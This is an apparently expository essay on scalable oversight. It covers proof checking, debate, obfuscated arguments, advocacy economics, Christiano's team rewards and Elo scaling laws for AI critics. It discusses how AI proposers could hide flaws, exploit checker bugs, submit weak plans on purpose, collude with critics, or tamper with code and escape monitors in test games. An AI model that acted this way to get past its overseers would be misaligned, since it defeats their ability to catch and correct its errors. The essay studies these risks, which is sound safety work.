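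Even when the formal statement is the right one, a successful check may not show that the written argument is correct. In *Navier–Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) point out that an AI system translating a written proof into Lean can change the argument until Lean accepts it. They found that OpenAI's Lean proof of a result about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, doesn't correspond to the written proof. The Lean proof still establishes its own theorem, but someone who wants to reuse a step from the written proof can't rely on the Lean check to confirm that step.

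The checker may also have bugs. Breitner recalls a short spike of them in 2026, when AI models became very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Some people worried that an AI system would exploit a bug instead of writing a proof, though Breitner had not seen one try this unless someone had asked it to. One defence is to run several independent checkers, in the hope that they don't share a bug. Another is to use a checker with a formal proof of its own correctness, such as Breitner's.

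Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton object to the whole approach in *The Industrialization of Noise* (2026). They argue that a theorem becomes accepted knowledge only after people have read, criticised and absorbed it, and that hundreds of unreadable proofs use up the limited attention this takes. This is a good reason to doubt that mathematicians will learn much from such proofs, but a weak one to doubt that the theorems are true. Before Christiano's employer could check a proof that an AI shares his values, he would need a formal statement of what that means, and nobody has one.

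### Questioning a stronger prover

A judge can sometimes check a claim by asking questions instead of reading a written proof. Suppose a prover tells a colour-blind judge that one of his two balls is red and the other green. The balls look identical to him, so he holds them behind his back, secretly tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, then shows them again and asks the prover whether he did. The prover can always answer correctly if the colours differ, but can only guess if they are the same, and the chance of guessing right 20 times in a row is about one in a million.

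This is an interactive proof. In the 1980s Oded Goldreich, Silvio Micali and Avi Wigderson used the same trick to let a judge confirm that two networks are not the same network with its points relabelled. The trick only works if the coin toss stays secret, since a prover who could see it would always pass.

Adi Shamir proved in 1990 that a judge with limited time and a source of random numbers can check the answer to any question in a class called PSPACE by questioning a single untrustworthy prover of unlimited ability. PSPACE contains every question that a computer could settle with a modest amount of memory, however long the calculation takes. The judge turns the question into algebra and asks the prover about values chosen at random. A prover who starts with a false claim has to support it with further false claims, and will almost certainly end up making one that the judge can check alone.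 As with Lean, somebody must first state the question precisely.

### Ideas that a stronger critic still can't score

In the examples from *Informed oversight*, the critic scores each idea and the proposer tries to get the highest score. If the proposer knows something the critic doesn't about what makes an idea good, the critic can't reward the proposer for using that knowledge well.

A complete Sudoku grid is trivial to check, as Wei notes in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, but the critic in the partial Sudoku sees only some of the cells. A computer could check those cells in an ordinary puzzle by trying to complete it, so suppose the grid is enormous. The critic can solve the original puzzle, but that doesn't guarantee it can solve the puzzle with the proposer's cells fixed, which it must do to score them. This new puzzle may have only one solution or none. If a long search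 finds nothing, the critic still can't tell whether the cells are wrong or the solution is just hard to find.

*Informed oversight* gives another example of how little extra ability may help. It uses a one-way function O, such as the widely used SHA-256, which is easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. The proposer must produce a string *y* that equals O(111*x*) for some *x*, where 111*x* is *x* with three ones in front, and the critic must check that it has. The proposer picks an *x*, computes *y* in a fraction of a second and hands over only *y*. If *x* is 200 bits long and the critic has no better method than trying every possibility, it has 2^200 candidates to search. A million is about 2^20, so making the critic a million times faster helps only as much as shortening *x* to 180 bits, which still leaves far too many candidates to try.

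Suppose instead that the critic wants a string that does *not* have this form for any short *x*. An honest proposer can draw a string at random, which almost certainly meets the goal. A dishonest one can submit O(111*x*) for a short *x*, which looks just as random to the critic. Because the critic can't tell the two strings apart, it has to give them the same score. A high score rewards the dishonest proposer, and a low score gives the honest one no reason to produce a valid string. The same problem arises with the cat pictures that may contain hidden messages.

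A comment on the page explains when it helps to require an explanation from the proposer. In the Sudoku and the first one-way function, the proposer has a short proof that its answer is good (the full grid or *x*), and the critic can withhold the reward unless it sees that proof. In the other two cases, the only short proof available shows that an answer is *bad*, and the dishonest proposer who could supply it has no incentive to do so. An honest proposer has no short proof that its answer is good. In the reversed one-way function, the critic could insist on a provably random way of generating the string, but *Informed oversight* notes that this doesn't seem to carry over to very different problems.

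Rewarding explanations can also change which ideas the proposer picks. Christiano raised the possibility of rewarding an AI for the critic's evaluation plus a measure of how informative its explanation is. Saunders, in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations*, points out that this can distort the AI's choice of action whenever a good explanation would lower the evaluation. The AI may also favour actions because there is a lot to explain about them.

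All these examples rest on Christiano's point that the proposer may have thoughts that a smarter critic never has. Suppose there are a billion possible lines of argument, and the proposer explores 1,000 of them at random, one of which leads it to its plan. A critic that explores 100,000, a hundred times as many, has only a one in 10,000 chance of finding that argument. If the proposer writes the argument down, the critic can probably assess it, and more easily than the proposer could. But if the proposer just acts on it, the critic sees the plan without the reasons for it. So access to the proposer's reasoning may help the critic more than a large advantage in ability.

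### Debate

When the only short proof shows that the idea is bad, someone other than the proposer needs a reason to produce it. Christiano gave this job to team B. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) turned the arrangement into a game. Two AI systems answer a question and take turns making short statements, a human judge picks the winner, and each system tries only to win. The central hope is that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

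Their example is counting primes. Suppose Alice says there are 19 primes up to 64, when there are really 18. Bob says 18, and the judge can't tell who is right, so Alice has to split her total between 1–32 and 33–64. The true counts are 11 and 7, so at least one of her numbers must be false. If she answers 11 and 8, Bob picks the second range, and she has to split her 8 the same way. After six splits she has to defend a claim about a single number, perhaps that 49 is prime, and the judge can see that it is 7 × 7. Doubling the range adds only one more split, and the judge still only has to do some addition and check one number.

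The same idea works for much more than primes. Irving and colleagues model the judge as a fast algorithm. On his own he can settle questions in P, and with a certificate from one system he can settle those in NP. If one system proposes an idea and the other raises a single objection, as in Christiano's story, he can settle questions one level higher, of the form "is there an idea that survives every objection?" If the number of statements can grow with the length of the question, optimal debate reaches all of PSPACE. Interactive proofs reach the same class, but the judge in a debate doesn't need random numbers or algebra, because the opponent decides where to look.

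Irving and colleagues call this an analogy, and it depends on strong assumptions. The judge must be reliable on the last, smallest claim. Both debaters must play optimally, so Bob must always know which of Alice's ranges contains the lie. The theorem therefore allows the *judge* to be exponentially weaker than the proposer, but not the critic, who must be able to find the false part every time.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

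Bob knew where Alice's lie was because he could count the primes himself. When he can't, he can run into the obfuscated arguments problem, which Beth Barnes and Christiano described and named in 2020.

Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps, one of which is wrong, and neither she nor Bob knows which. Bob has good reason to think the conclusion is false, but each step looks 99 per cent likely to him. If he has to name the wrong step, he has a one in a hundred chance of getting it right. If the judge let him win just for saying that there must be a mistake somewhere, he could say the same about every sound argument with 100 steps, and the judge would reject those too. Building such an argument may take Alice little effort, while finding the flaw may be as hard as reversing a one-way function. If so, no realistic capability gap in Bob's favour is large enough.

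In 2023, Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras designed debate rules that let an honest debater win with a modest amount of computation, even against an opponent who uses exponentially more. The honest debater must be able to settle the question itself by following a step-by-step procedure, so the rules don't help with conclusions that an AI has reached by something like intuition, without being able to list the steps.

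Their prover-estimator debate, from 2025, addresses the obfuscated arguments problem. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives a probability for each and doesn't have to say which is false. Alice then picks one and says whether his estimate is too high or too low. They repeat this with the chosen claim until they reach one the judge can check. Bob can give every step in the 100-step argument a probability of 99 per cent. If the errors are independent, the chance that all the steps are right is only about 37 per cent, so he has cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. To beat him, Alice would have to show that a particular estimate is off, and she doesn't know where the flaw is either.

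Under their assumptions, an honest debater can win with about as much computation as its opponent. The most important assumption is stability, which means that small errors in the probabilities don't change the conclusion much. An argument that needs 100 steps to all be true isn't stable. If every step is in fact certain but Bob puts each at 99 per cent, his error on any one step is too small to notice, yet together the errors take the conclusion from certain to less likely than not. An honest Alice therefore needs a different kind of argument, such as one that draws on many separate pieces of evidence, where slightly misjudging each makes little difference overall. Some true claims may have no such argument. The result also assumes that the judge is accurate enough on the smallest claims and that training produces debaters who play the game well.

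Sarah Ball, Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved a more pessimistic result in 2025 about filters, separate programs that screen what goes into an AI model or comes out of it. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, for some models no efficient filter can catch all harmful prompts, because an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that the filter can't distinguish from innocent ones. They also describe a setting in which filtering the outputs is intractable. They conclude that a system's judgement can't be separated from its intelligence. The proof shows that bad cases exist, but not how often they will affect a particular company's filter. It also covers only filters that work from outside the model, so it doesn't rule out a critic that can examine the model's internal workings.

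### Is alignment research easier to evaluate than to do?

Jan Leike, who has led alignment teams at OpenAI and Anthropic, hopes to delegate much of alignment research to AI systems, which would leave people to judge the results. His general principle is that evaluation is easier than generation. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he considers a language model that writes an entire code base. People will miss many of its subtle bugs, but if a second model points to a possible bug, they can decide whether it is real much more easily than they could have found it themselves.

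Leike accepts some false rejections, since AI systems can always produce more proposals, but false acceptances are dangerous. He doubts that unaided people will be able to avoid them and is more optimistic about people helped by AI critics. For that optimism to be justified, people with AI help need only be better at evaluating proposals than at producing them.

*My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, traces much of his disagreement with Christiano to Christiano's belief that checking solutions is generally easy, which would make delegation viable in general. Wentworth thinks even ordinary experience counts against this belief. When he looks at the goods in his own house, he sees flaws that buyers failed to notice. He has also described how his uncle, who is in the septic business, hired someone to write an app to track his customers.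 The uncle can tell that the app is slow and buggy, but he can't tell a good developer from a bad one until he has paid for the whole app, and he can't afford to keep trying.

People who side with Christiano reply that this confuses two claims. A refrigerator with an unnoticed flaw shows that checking isn't always easy, but Leike's principle fails only if designing a better refrigerator is easier than noticing the flaw. That seems right, but it doesn't help the employer much, because he needs to know whether he can check the properties that matter to him. Wei's examples of easy checking include a website like Instagram, which takes a team of engineers years to write. Anyone can quickly see that the site works, but a visitor can't see whether it is secure.

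The two sides come closest to a test in security. Sceptics say that secure software is easier to write than to verify, since an attacker needs to hide only one hole and the reviewer has to look everywhere. Their opponents reply that reviewers can send back anything they find unclear, and that a hole is usually easy to confirm once somebody points it out. For example, laypeople can generally recognise the trick in entries to a contest for innocent-looking but malicious C programs soon after someone explains it. A convincing counterexample would be a real vulnerability that remains hard to confirm after an expert has explained it. Sceptics answer that people would rarely notice such cases even if they were common. They add that juries are often unreliable even though lawyers on both sides explain the evidence to them.

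Sceptics also have a counting argument. Of all the ten-page documents that would convince a given reader, only a tiny fraction describe a plan that would work, because being right is a demanding extra condition. This would be decisive if proposers picked at random among convincing documents. But people don't write that way, and the same argument would imply that nearly all convincing human research is wrong. Sceptics reply that a human researcher can often trust the process that led to the document, and that an AI's process may be very different. So the dispute again depends on whether the critic can see how the proposer reached its idea.

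Joe Carlsmith, in a 2025 essay from his series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, suggests that how well people can evaluate alignment research depends on its type. Much of it consists of experiments, and he thinks people have a good record of evaluating normal science. Other parts are conceptual, and people evaluate them mainly by thinking about them. This method is weak, as human researchers still disagree about which existing alignment research is any good. He would automate the experimental work first and use it to improve the methods for evaluating the rest. He also distinguishes evaluating a piece of research from evaluating the process that produced it. A reviewer often has good evidence that a human colleague was honestly trying to get things right, but may lack that evidence for an AI.

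*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) gives further reasons not to rely on the human record. Training selects for mistakes that reviewers are least likely to catch, and AI mistakes may not resemble the human ones that reviewers know how to look for. Humans may be unable to evaluate some arguments at all. Different AI systems may also make the same mistakes, because they share training data or even weights. That would weaken Leike's plan, which adds an AI critic to human review, because the critic might miss the same bug that the AI programmer left in.

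## What proposer and critic reveal when each wants to win

The stopping rule assumed that the critic reports whatever it finds. But in Christiano's setup, the employer rewards team A for getting an idea accepted and team B for getting it rejected, so each team will show the employer what helps its case and withhold the rest. Economists have studied such contests since the 1980s, often assuming that people can withhold evidence but can't fake it.

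### What a judge can learn from silence

Suppose a contractor wants to sell a control program for a pumping station. The contractor has run 50 tests, and one failed because the pump overheats when two particular valves are shut together. The contractor hands over the 49 reports of successful tests and doesn't mention the failure.

If a contractor reports 49 successful tests to a sceptical judge who knows there were 50, the judge will assume the missing one failed. The contractor therefore gains nothing by leaving out a failure, and one with 50 successes will show them all. Economists call this unravelling. *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1986) found that a sceptical judge may not need a critic, provided he understands what the contractor wants and knows a good deal about the subject. A judge who doesn't know how many tests there were could mistake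 49 reported successes for a perfect record.

A critic can make up for this judge's lack of knowledge and scepticism. If someone who wants the sale to fail has the test log, they will show the judge the failed test, and he only has to read it. Milgrom and Roberts found that competition can work this way if the parties' interests are opposed enough. In other cases, the judge may need both an opponent and his own scepticism. According to the encyclopedia entry *Paul Milgrom*, even a naive judge gets it right if the parties are equally well informed, both have evidence that demonstrates the truth, and one of them prefers the decision the judge would make if he knew everything.

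In this example, knowing about the flaw helps more than ability. Suppose there are 1,000 combinations of valve settings and only one causes the failure. A good engineer without the log can try 300 combinations before the decision, so she has a 30 per cent chance of finding it. An engineer who works twice as fast has a 60 per cent chance. A clerk with the log is certain to find it. The clerk also provides stronger evidence when he finds nothing. If a fifth of such programs have a flaw like this, there is still a 9 per cent chance of one after the faster engineer has found nothing. If the clerk finds no failure in the log, and the contractor tested every combination, there is no chance of one.

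This supports Christiano's wish that team B know everything team A knows, but only for flaws that team A knows about. If the contractor never tried the fatal combination, the log won't help, and only the engineer might find the problem. The judge therefore also needs a critic able enough to catch the proposer's honest mistakes, because access to the proposer's knowledge protects him only from concealment.

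*A Theorem on Bayesian Updating* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2019) shows that adding a party, such as another critic, can leave the judge worse off when disclosing evidence is burdensome. Each party may disclose less because it expects the others to disclose more.

### Why two advocates may search harder than one investigator

In the work discussed so far, the parties already had their evidence. In *Advocates* (1999), Dewatripont and Tirole asked how an employer can get people to look for evidence when he can't check how hard they looked and can only tie their pay to his decision.

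Suppose a decision-maker has to choose whether to expand a project, cancel it or leave it alone. Someone can look for a good reason to expand it for $10,000, with a 30 per cent chance of finding one. Looking for a good reason to cancel costs the same and has the same chance of success. If both searches succeed, or neither does, the project should stay as it is.

A single investigator who has found a reason to expand a project has little interest in looking for a reason to cancel it, because the two reasons would offset each other and the project would stay as it is. He will look only if he is paid more when the project stays as it is than when it expands. By the same argument, if he finds a reason to cancel first, he will look for a reason to expand only if no change pays him more than cancellation. But then he can earn the highest pay by doing nothing, since the project also stays as it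 is when he finds no reasons.

Hiring two advocates solves this. The employer promises to pay one advocate about $47,600 if the employer expands the project, and the other the same amount if the employer cancels it. An advocate who searches wins by finding a reason when the other doesn't, which happens 0.3 × 0.7 = 21 per cent of the time. On average, the pay just covers the cost of the search, and an advocate who doesn't search never wins.

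Dewatripont and Tirole's case for advocates depends on tying pay to the decision. A company that pays outsiders for each security hole they demonstrate is paying for evidence instead, and it could pay one investigator for evidence on both sides. The case for advocates is strongest where the employer can recognise good evidence but can't define it in a contract.

*Sequential Advocacy* (Beniers, Dur and Swank, 2003) added a second round of searching. Suppose each side has a 60 per cent chance of having a good reason, and a round of searching finds an existing reason half the time. If the advocate for expansion succeeds in the first round, its opponent can at best keep the project as it is, and gives up if that pays nothing. To keep both searching for two rounds, the employer has to pay each about $46,700 when the project stays as it is and $93,300 for a win. The advocates then each earn about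 $30,000 more than they spend, partly because the project may stay as it is without any effort from them.

Letting one side go first is cheaper. Once the employer has seen the case for expansion, he can offer the critic $33,300 for evidence strong enough to keep the project as it is, which just covers the cost of the critic's search. With one round each, the two sides search less than before, and giving each side two rounds takes longer. Christiano's arrangement already has this order, because team B can't criticise an idea until team A has proposed it.

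### Who should have to prove their case

Often neither side can prove anything, and the judge still has to decide. *Adversarial and Inquisitorial Procedures in Arbitration* (Shin, 1998) compares an arbitrator who hears two opposed parties with one who investigates alone. Hearing the parties is strictly better, even if the lone arbitrator is on average as well informed as they are, because an arbitrator who hears both can choose which one has to prove its case.

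Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose half of all ideas are sound. The proposer can prove that a sound idea is sound 90 per cent of the time, and the critic can prove that a flawed one is flawed 30 per cent of the time. If neither offers proof, the chance that the idea is sound is

0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.7) = 12.5 per cent.

If both sides are silent, the judge should reject the idea. The burden of proof lies with the proposer because it is better informed, which makes its silence stronger evidence than the critic's. If the critic instead has the 90 per cent chance of finding the answer, silence on both sides means that the idea is probably sound. In both cases the judge gets 5 per cent of ideas wrong, compared with 20 per cent for a judge who investigates alone, finds the answer 60 per cent of the time and otherwise guesses.

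Two parties who each have a 60 per cent chance would also leave the judge wrong about 20 per cent of the time, so in this version the whole benefit comes from one side knowing more. Improving one party's information also has increasing returns here, as the 1997 version of Shin's paper reports for his fuller model. With the critic at 60 per cent, raising the proposer from 30 to 60 per cent does not reduce the judge's errors, but raising it from 60 to 90 per cent reduces them from 20 to 5 per cent.

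The judge has to know which side is better informed. If he wrongly puts the burden on the critic when the proposer is the one with the 90 per cent chance, he misjudges 35 per cent of ideas, far more than if he had investigated alone. Many sound ideas also have no short proof, as with the cat pictures that may contain hidden messages, so the judge can rely only on the critic's silence. If half of all ideas are sound, that silence can make him 98 per cent sure of an idea only if the critic could have proved about 98 per cent of flaws.

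*Efficient communication in organizations* (Vaccari, 2026) drops the assumption that nobody can lie, but penalizes larger lies more. Suppose each idea has a quality score and the judge should accept those at zero or above. Winning is worth 1 to each side, and a false report carries a penalty equal to its distance from the truth. The proposer reports first, publicly, and the critic can get the idea rejected only by reporting a score at least one point lower than the proposer's.

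If an idea's true score is 0.4 and the proposer says so, the critic has to report −0.6 to defeat it. The penalty for that lie is 1, as much as the critic would gain by winning, so the critic tells the truth. If the true score is 0.1 and the proposer claims 0.4, the penalty for the same report is only 0.1 + 0.6 = 0.7, and the critic can profitably defeat a sound idea. The proposer therefore has a reason not to exaggerate. In this equilibrium both sides tell the truth, so neither incurs a penalty for lying. Vaccari shows that hearing opposed parties one after the other in public is the only simple procedure that works this well and also withstands collusion.

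### When the proposer pays for the research

Wald's tester paid for each observation and made the decision. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) splits these roles between a proposer and a judge. The proposer pays for the research, publishes the results as they come in and decides when to stop. It gains from approval whether or not the idea is sound. The judge makes the final decision.

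Suppose 40 per cent of ideas are sound, and the judge gains 1 by accepting a sound idea and loses 4 by accepting a flawed one. He breaks even when he accepts an idea that is 80 per cent likely to be sound. If research is free and nobody is in a hurry, a proposer who can make a single take-it-or-leave-it request will keep researching until the evidence makes the idea exactly 80 per cent likely to be sound. Every sound idea passes, but so do one in six flawed ones. The judge's gains and losses cancel out, so he is no better off than if he had rejected everything.

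He could announce a higher bar in advance. With free research, that removes as many false acceptances as he likes. But when research is costly, a higher bar also makes the proposer give up sooner. In the following illustration of their model, delay itself costs nothing, and research costs enough that a proposer facing an 80 per cent bar gives up when the chance that its idea is sound falls to 20 per cent:

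| Bar for approval | Chance at which the proposer gives up | Sound ideas approved | Flawed ideas approved | Judge's average gain per idea |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 20% | 67% | 11% | 0 |
| 90% | 28% | 44% | 3% | 0.10 |
| 95% | 36% | 17% | 0.6% | 0.05 |
| 99% | 58% | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The best bar here is about 90 per cent. A judge who sets it higher to be safe can end up with no evidence. At 99 per cent the proposer never starts, because the initial chance of 40 per cent is already below the point at which it would give up.

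The outcome is worse still if the judge can't commit to a bar. Because he doesn't pay for the research, he is tempted to ask for more each time the proposer returns, and a proposer who expects this gives up earlier. Henry and Ottaviani prove that both sides do better when the judge commits to a more lenient bar. They see a similar progression in US drug regulation, where a 1938 law allowed the FDA to ask for more evidence and amendments in 1962 moved it towards setting standards before research begins.

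They also find that if research is expensive enough, society does best when the proposer can make the take-it-or-leave-it request. This doesn't apply to Christiano's employer, because it counts the proposer's gain from approval as a benefit to society. A drug company's profit may deserve some weight, but the employer has no reason to value an AI getting its plan accepted. If only the judge's interests count, committing to a bar is at least as good as either alternative.

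The employer could pay for the research himself, so that the proposer has no reason to give up on a sound idea after a run of bad luck. But the proposer would have no reason to give up on a flawed idea either, so the employer would need a rule for when to stop funding it.

### Christiano's reward rules

*Adversarial collaboration* lists several rules for rewarding the two teams. Christiano doesn't analyse them formally, but these models help show where each rule could fail.

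A team B that will try anything to win may claim that a flaw is serious but too subtle to explain, make emotional appeals or even threaten people. One rule lets the employer respond by declaring a tie, so that he neither uses the idea nor rewards team B. But team B also gets nothing when he accepts the idea, so it has no reason to look for flaws it can't explain, or to mention them. He could pay something for a tie, but then team B could earn it with vague warnings. Beniers and colleagues found the same problem with paying advocates when nothing changes. A tie without a reward is a good rule only if team B can explain most of the serious flaws.

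Christiano would also let team A answer criticisms and revise its plan. But if team A can earn more after its first plan fails, it may submit a weak plan on purpose, so he suggests hiring a new team, A′, for each new round. This gives team A a strong reason to get its plan right the first time, but it doesn't make the review more reliable. If each flawed plan has a 5 per cent chance of passing, there is about an even chance that at least one of 14 will pass, whether they come from one team or 14.

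Another worry is that team B might go soft on an idea it wants the employer to accept, and that team A might choose ideas with this in mind. Christiano's answer is to make the rewards so large that both teams care much more about winning than about what the employer accepts. How large is that? Let *v* be what acceptance is worth to team B, *K* the cost of searching, *x* the chance that a search finds a flaw and *e* the chance that the employer understands it. Searching is worthwhile for team B only if its reward is at least

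*v* + *K*/(*xe*).

With *K* at $10,000, *x* at 0.3 and *e* at 0.6, the reward must exceed *v* by about $55,600. The employer can estimate that margin from experience, but *v* is hidden. If the idea is an AI that would serve both teams' interests for decades, *v* might be larger than any reward he could offer. Similarly, Vaccari's results show that parties whose interests are close enough can agree on a story before the judge hears them. Team B should therefore share team A's knowledge but not its goals, which may be difficult if both are copies of one AI system.

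Christiano then compares two rules for rewarding team A. The employer can reward plans that sound good to him before team B responds, or only plans that survive team B's criticism. Under the first rule, team A has no reason to fix flaws that are hard to spot, and the employer will have to reject many plans. Christiano still prefers the first rule if it works, because team A then isn't designing plans to get past team B.

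Whether he is right depends on how much harder the flaws become to find when survival is rewarded. Suppose the employer accepts 90 per cent of sound plans under both rules. If the employer rewards plausibility, 10 per cent of plans are sound and 5 per cent of flawed ones pass, so an accepted plan is sound with probability 0.67. If the employer rewards survival, team A fixes more flaws and 30 per cent of plans are sound. Accepted plans are then more reliable than under the plausibility rule if fewer than about 19 per cent of flawed plans pass, and less reliable if more do. Rewarding plausibility also requires more than seven plans for each one accepted. Christiano suggests repeating the process so that the employer learns what to look for, but he expects this to lead eventually to the same overfitting.

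His last suggestion is a team C that is better equipped than either of the others. In one version, team C looks for further flaws in plans that have survived team B, and team A doesn't care what team C finds. This would give the employer the independent check he needs to detect judge exploitation. In the earlier example, 35 of the original proposer's 305 accepted ideas were flawed, against 420 of the cleverer proposer's 690. A team C that finds 80 per cent of the remaining flaws would object to 9 per cent of the first group and 49 per cent of the second. But team A must really not care, because if the employer uses team C's findings to decide whom to hire next, future versions of team A will learn to get past team C too.

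In the other version, team C coaches the employer before he sees a plan, and loses reward if he accepts one that team B later overturns. With only this penalty, team C's safest strategy is to tell him to reject everything. Team C would also need to lose reward when he rejects a plan in which team B can find no serious flaw. Even then, the coaching can only be as good as team B is at finding flaws, because team C loses no reward when he accepts a plan whose flaws team B misses.

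Beniers and colleagues mention a different use for a third party. If one advocate finds evidence early and its opponent loses interest, the employer can hire someone new and pay them for finding evidence on the other side. That side still gets searched, and the employer doesn't have to promise the first two advocates a reward for a tie.

### When the judge can't verify or follow the evidence

Unravelling fails if the contractor can forge the fiftieth test report. Shin (1994) pointed out in *The Burden of Proof in a Game of Persuasion* that it also fails if the judge can't tell whether a silent party is hiding something or has nothing to show. Dewatripont and Tirole's advocates become dangerous if they can forge evidence, because paying them according to the decision then rewards forgery as much as research. Henry and Ottaviani's results still hold when the proposer keeps its findings private,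 provided it can prove what it discloses and the judge can see how long the research lasted. Otherwise it could hide bad results.

Some weaker forms of verification may be enough. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) studies a party that learns in secret and can misreport only to a limited extent. The judge is as sceptical as possible and still learns everything the party discovered. Renou and colleagues (2021) let two experts say anything, and show that comparing their advice can replace a promise to tell the truth. But this is one possible equilibrium, and two experts with the same blind spot will agree, so comparing them won't expose it.

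A judge who can't follow the evidence is in much the same position as one who can't verify it. In the pumping station example, the clerk's log would be useless to a judge who couldn't understand the failed test. A proposer can also deliberately make the evidence harder to follow. Persson (2017), in *Attention Manipulation*, finds that rules requiring information in an easy format can fail if a seller makes the product itself more complicated. Christiano's suggestion of limiting team A to the kinds of proposal the employer can most easily understand addresses this problem, but it also excludes some good ideas.

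Rejecting every complicated proposal would go too far. In Asriyan, Foarta and Vanasco's (2021) model of people who design products or policies for others to approve, proposals become more complex but better when the designers' interests are closer to those of the people deciding, and more complex but worse when demand is higher or designers face less competition. The judge therefore needs to know something about the proposer's motives to interpret a proposal's complexity.

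Even in a simple game, people may not judge as these models assume. *Persuasion Bias in Science* reports an experiment in which researchers could select their samples to win an evaluator's approval. The researchers behaved much as theory predicted, but the evaluators deviated from it significantly. An employer who relies on his own scepticism should test it first, for instance on proposals whose flaws he will learn about afterwards.

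## Experiments that vary the ability of critic and proposer

Researchers can test how strong a critic has to be by giving critics of different ability the same flawed ideas and counting the flaws each one catches. AI models are convenient for this because researchers can pair every critic with every proposer and repeat a task as often as they like. These experiments have mostly used games, code and mathematics problems, where somebody already knows the right answer.

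### Ratings borrowed from chess

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, set up four games in which one AI model tries to get away with something and another tries to stop it. In each game they rated every model twice, once in the proposer's role and once in the critic's, using the Elo system from chess. Only the difference between two ratings matters in this system. If the critic's rating is *C* and the proposer's is *P*, the critic wins with probability

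1 / (1 + 10^((*P* − *C*)/400)).

Equal players each win half the games. A critic 200 points ahead wins 76 per cent, one 400 ahead wins 91 per cent, and one 400 behind wins 9 per cent.

Engels and colleagues measured general ability by the models' ratings on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. They proposed that skill at a particular game rises with general ability along a curve with two plateaus. Below a certain level of general ability, a model plays so badly that small improvements make no difference. Above that level, skill at the game rises in a straight line with general ability. The curve goes flat again once a model plays perfectly, as in noughts and crosses, where two perfect players always draw.

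They tested the curve on a counting game. Two players take turns adding between 1 and 4 to a running total, and whoever reaches 21 wins. The winning strategy is to leave the total at 1, 6, 11 or 16. The models wrote programs to play the game, and their ratings roughly followed the predicted shape. The upper plateau started where models had found the strategy.

The slope of the middle part differed a lot between the four main games. In Mafia, one player is secretly a killer, and five villagers try to identify the killer by talking and voting. Both roles improved with general ability, but the villagers improved faster, so extra ability helped detection more than deception. In debate, where the judge acts as the critic, the judge's rating rose with general ability while the debaters' ratings barely changed, as one would expect if a more persuasive advocate of the wrong answer also faces a more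 persuasive opponent. On one of the four sets of debate questions, though, neither role improved much.

In a game about tampering with code, the proposer's rating rose steeply and the critic's barely rose. More of the stronger proposers' attempts worked, but these proposers were no better at hiding what they had done. Critics caught working attempts about equally often, whoever had made them. In the last game, a role-played escape from a monitor, only the critic's side improved.

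These slopes matter even if the critic and the proposer are always the same model, with no capability gap. Suppose each new model's general capability rises by 100 points, which adds 100 points to its skill as a proposer but only 50 to its skill as a critic. The critic then loses 50 points relative to the proposer with every new model. In a game like Mafia, the critic would improve faster than the proposer instead. A gap that is large enough today may therefore be too small, or larger than necessary, for the next pair of models.

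Engels and colleagues also estimated how often oversight would succeed if the critic's side started 400 points behind in general ability. Their estimates were 51.7 per cent for debate, 13.5 per cent for Mafia, 10.0 per cent for the code game and 9.4 per cent for the escape game. A judge who guesses at random would succeed 50 per cent of the time in debate, whereas random play almost never wins the other games. So with a 400-point gap, the judge gains very little from the debate, even though debate has the highest success rate.

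Engels and colleagues obtained even these figures by choosing the number of oversight steps that gave the highest success rate in each game. With two steps, a trusted model checks one that is 200 points stronger, and that model then checks one another 200 points stronger. Both checks have to succeed, so if each works 70 per cent of the time, the chain works 49 per cent of the time. A single check across the full 400 points would do no better than the best number of steps, and often worse. Engels and colleagues also assumed that a model can be trusted as a critic once it has passed a check itself.

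### How large a lead the critic needs

The Elo formula can be turned around to answer Christiano's question of how much smarter the critic should be. If the judge can tolerate a miss rate of *m*, meaning that the critic loses a share *m* of its games, then the critic's rating has to exceed the proposer's by

400 · log₁₀((1 − *m*)/*m*).

The critic's rating must exceed the proposer's by about 380 points for a miss rate of 10 per cent, 800 for 1 per cent and 1,200 for 0.1 per cent. Each tenfold cut in the miss rate requires about 400 more points. In chess, 1,200 points is roughly the gap between the world champion and an ordinary club player.

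If ability has a price, the formula also gives a version of Christiano's second claim that doesn't depend on delay. In the earlier example, a fifth of ideas are flawed and accepting a flawed one costs $1 million. If each point of lead adds $10 to the cost of reviewing an idea, a critic about 820 points ahead minimises the total of review costs and expected losses, and it misses a little under 1 per cent of flaws. If accepting a flawed idea costs $10 million, the best lead is about 1,220 points. So the best lead grows with the logarithm of the stakes, as the required review time does under the simplest stopping rule.

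However, the lead in this formula is the critic's skill at finding flaws minus the proposer's skill at getting them through, not the difference in their general ability. A critic that gains only half a point of skill at the task for every point of general ability needs 2,400 points of general improvement to lead by 1,200, assuming that the two sides start level and the proposer doesn't improve. If the critic's skill at the task has plateaued, no amount of general improvement is enough. A task can also favour the critic, as in the code game, where even the strongest proposers won little more than half their games against the weakest critics.

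There are good reasons not to take the larger numbers literally. The models that Engels and colleagues tested ranged from 1,103 to 1,377 on Chatbot Arena, a spread of 274 points, so even their results for a 400-point deficit come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data. For those results they also assumed that no model had reached a plateau. They ran 50 escape games for each pair of models, which is too few to reliably distinguish a critic that misses 1 per cent of the time from one that misses 0.1 per cent. The first has a 60 per cent chance of winning all 50 games, and the second has a 95 per cent chance.

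The formula also doesn't account for blind spots. A critic that always misses a tenth of all flaws, as in the earlier example, will never appear more than about 380 points ahead. An employer who extended a straight line from early results would expect the critic to keep improving, and would not discover this limit until the critic reached it.

### Better proposers make mistakes that are harder to catch

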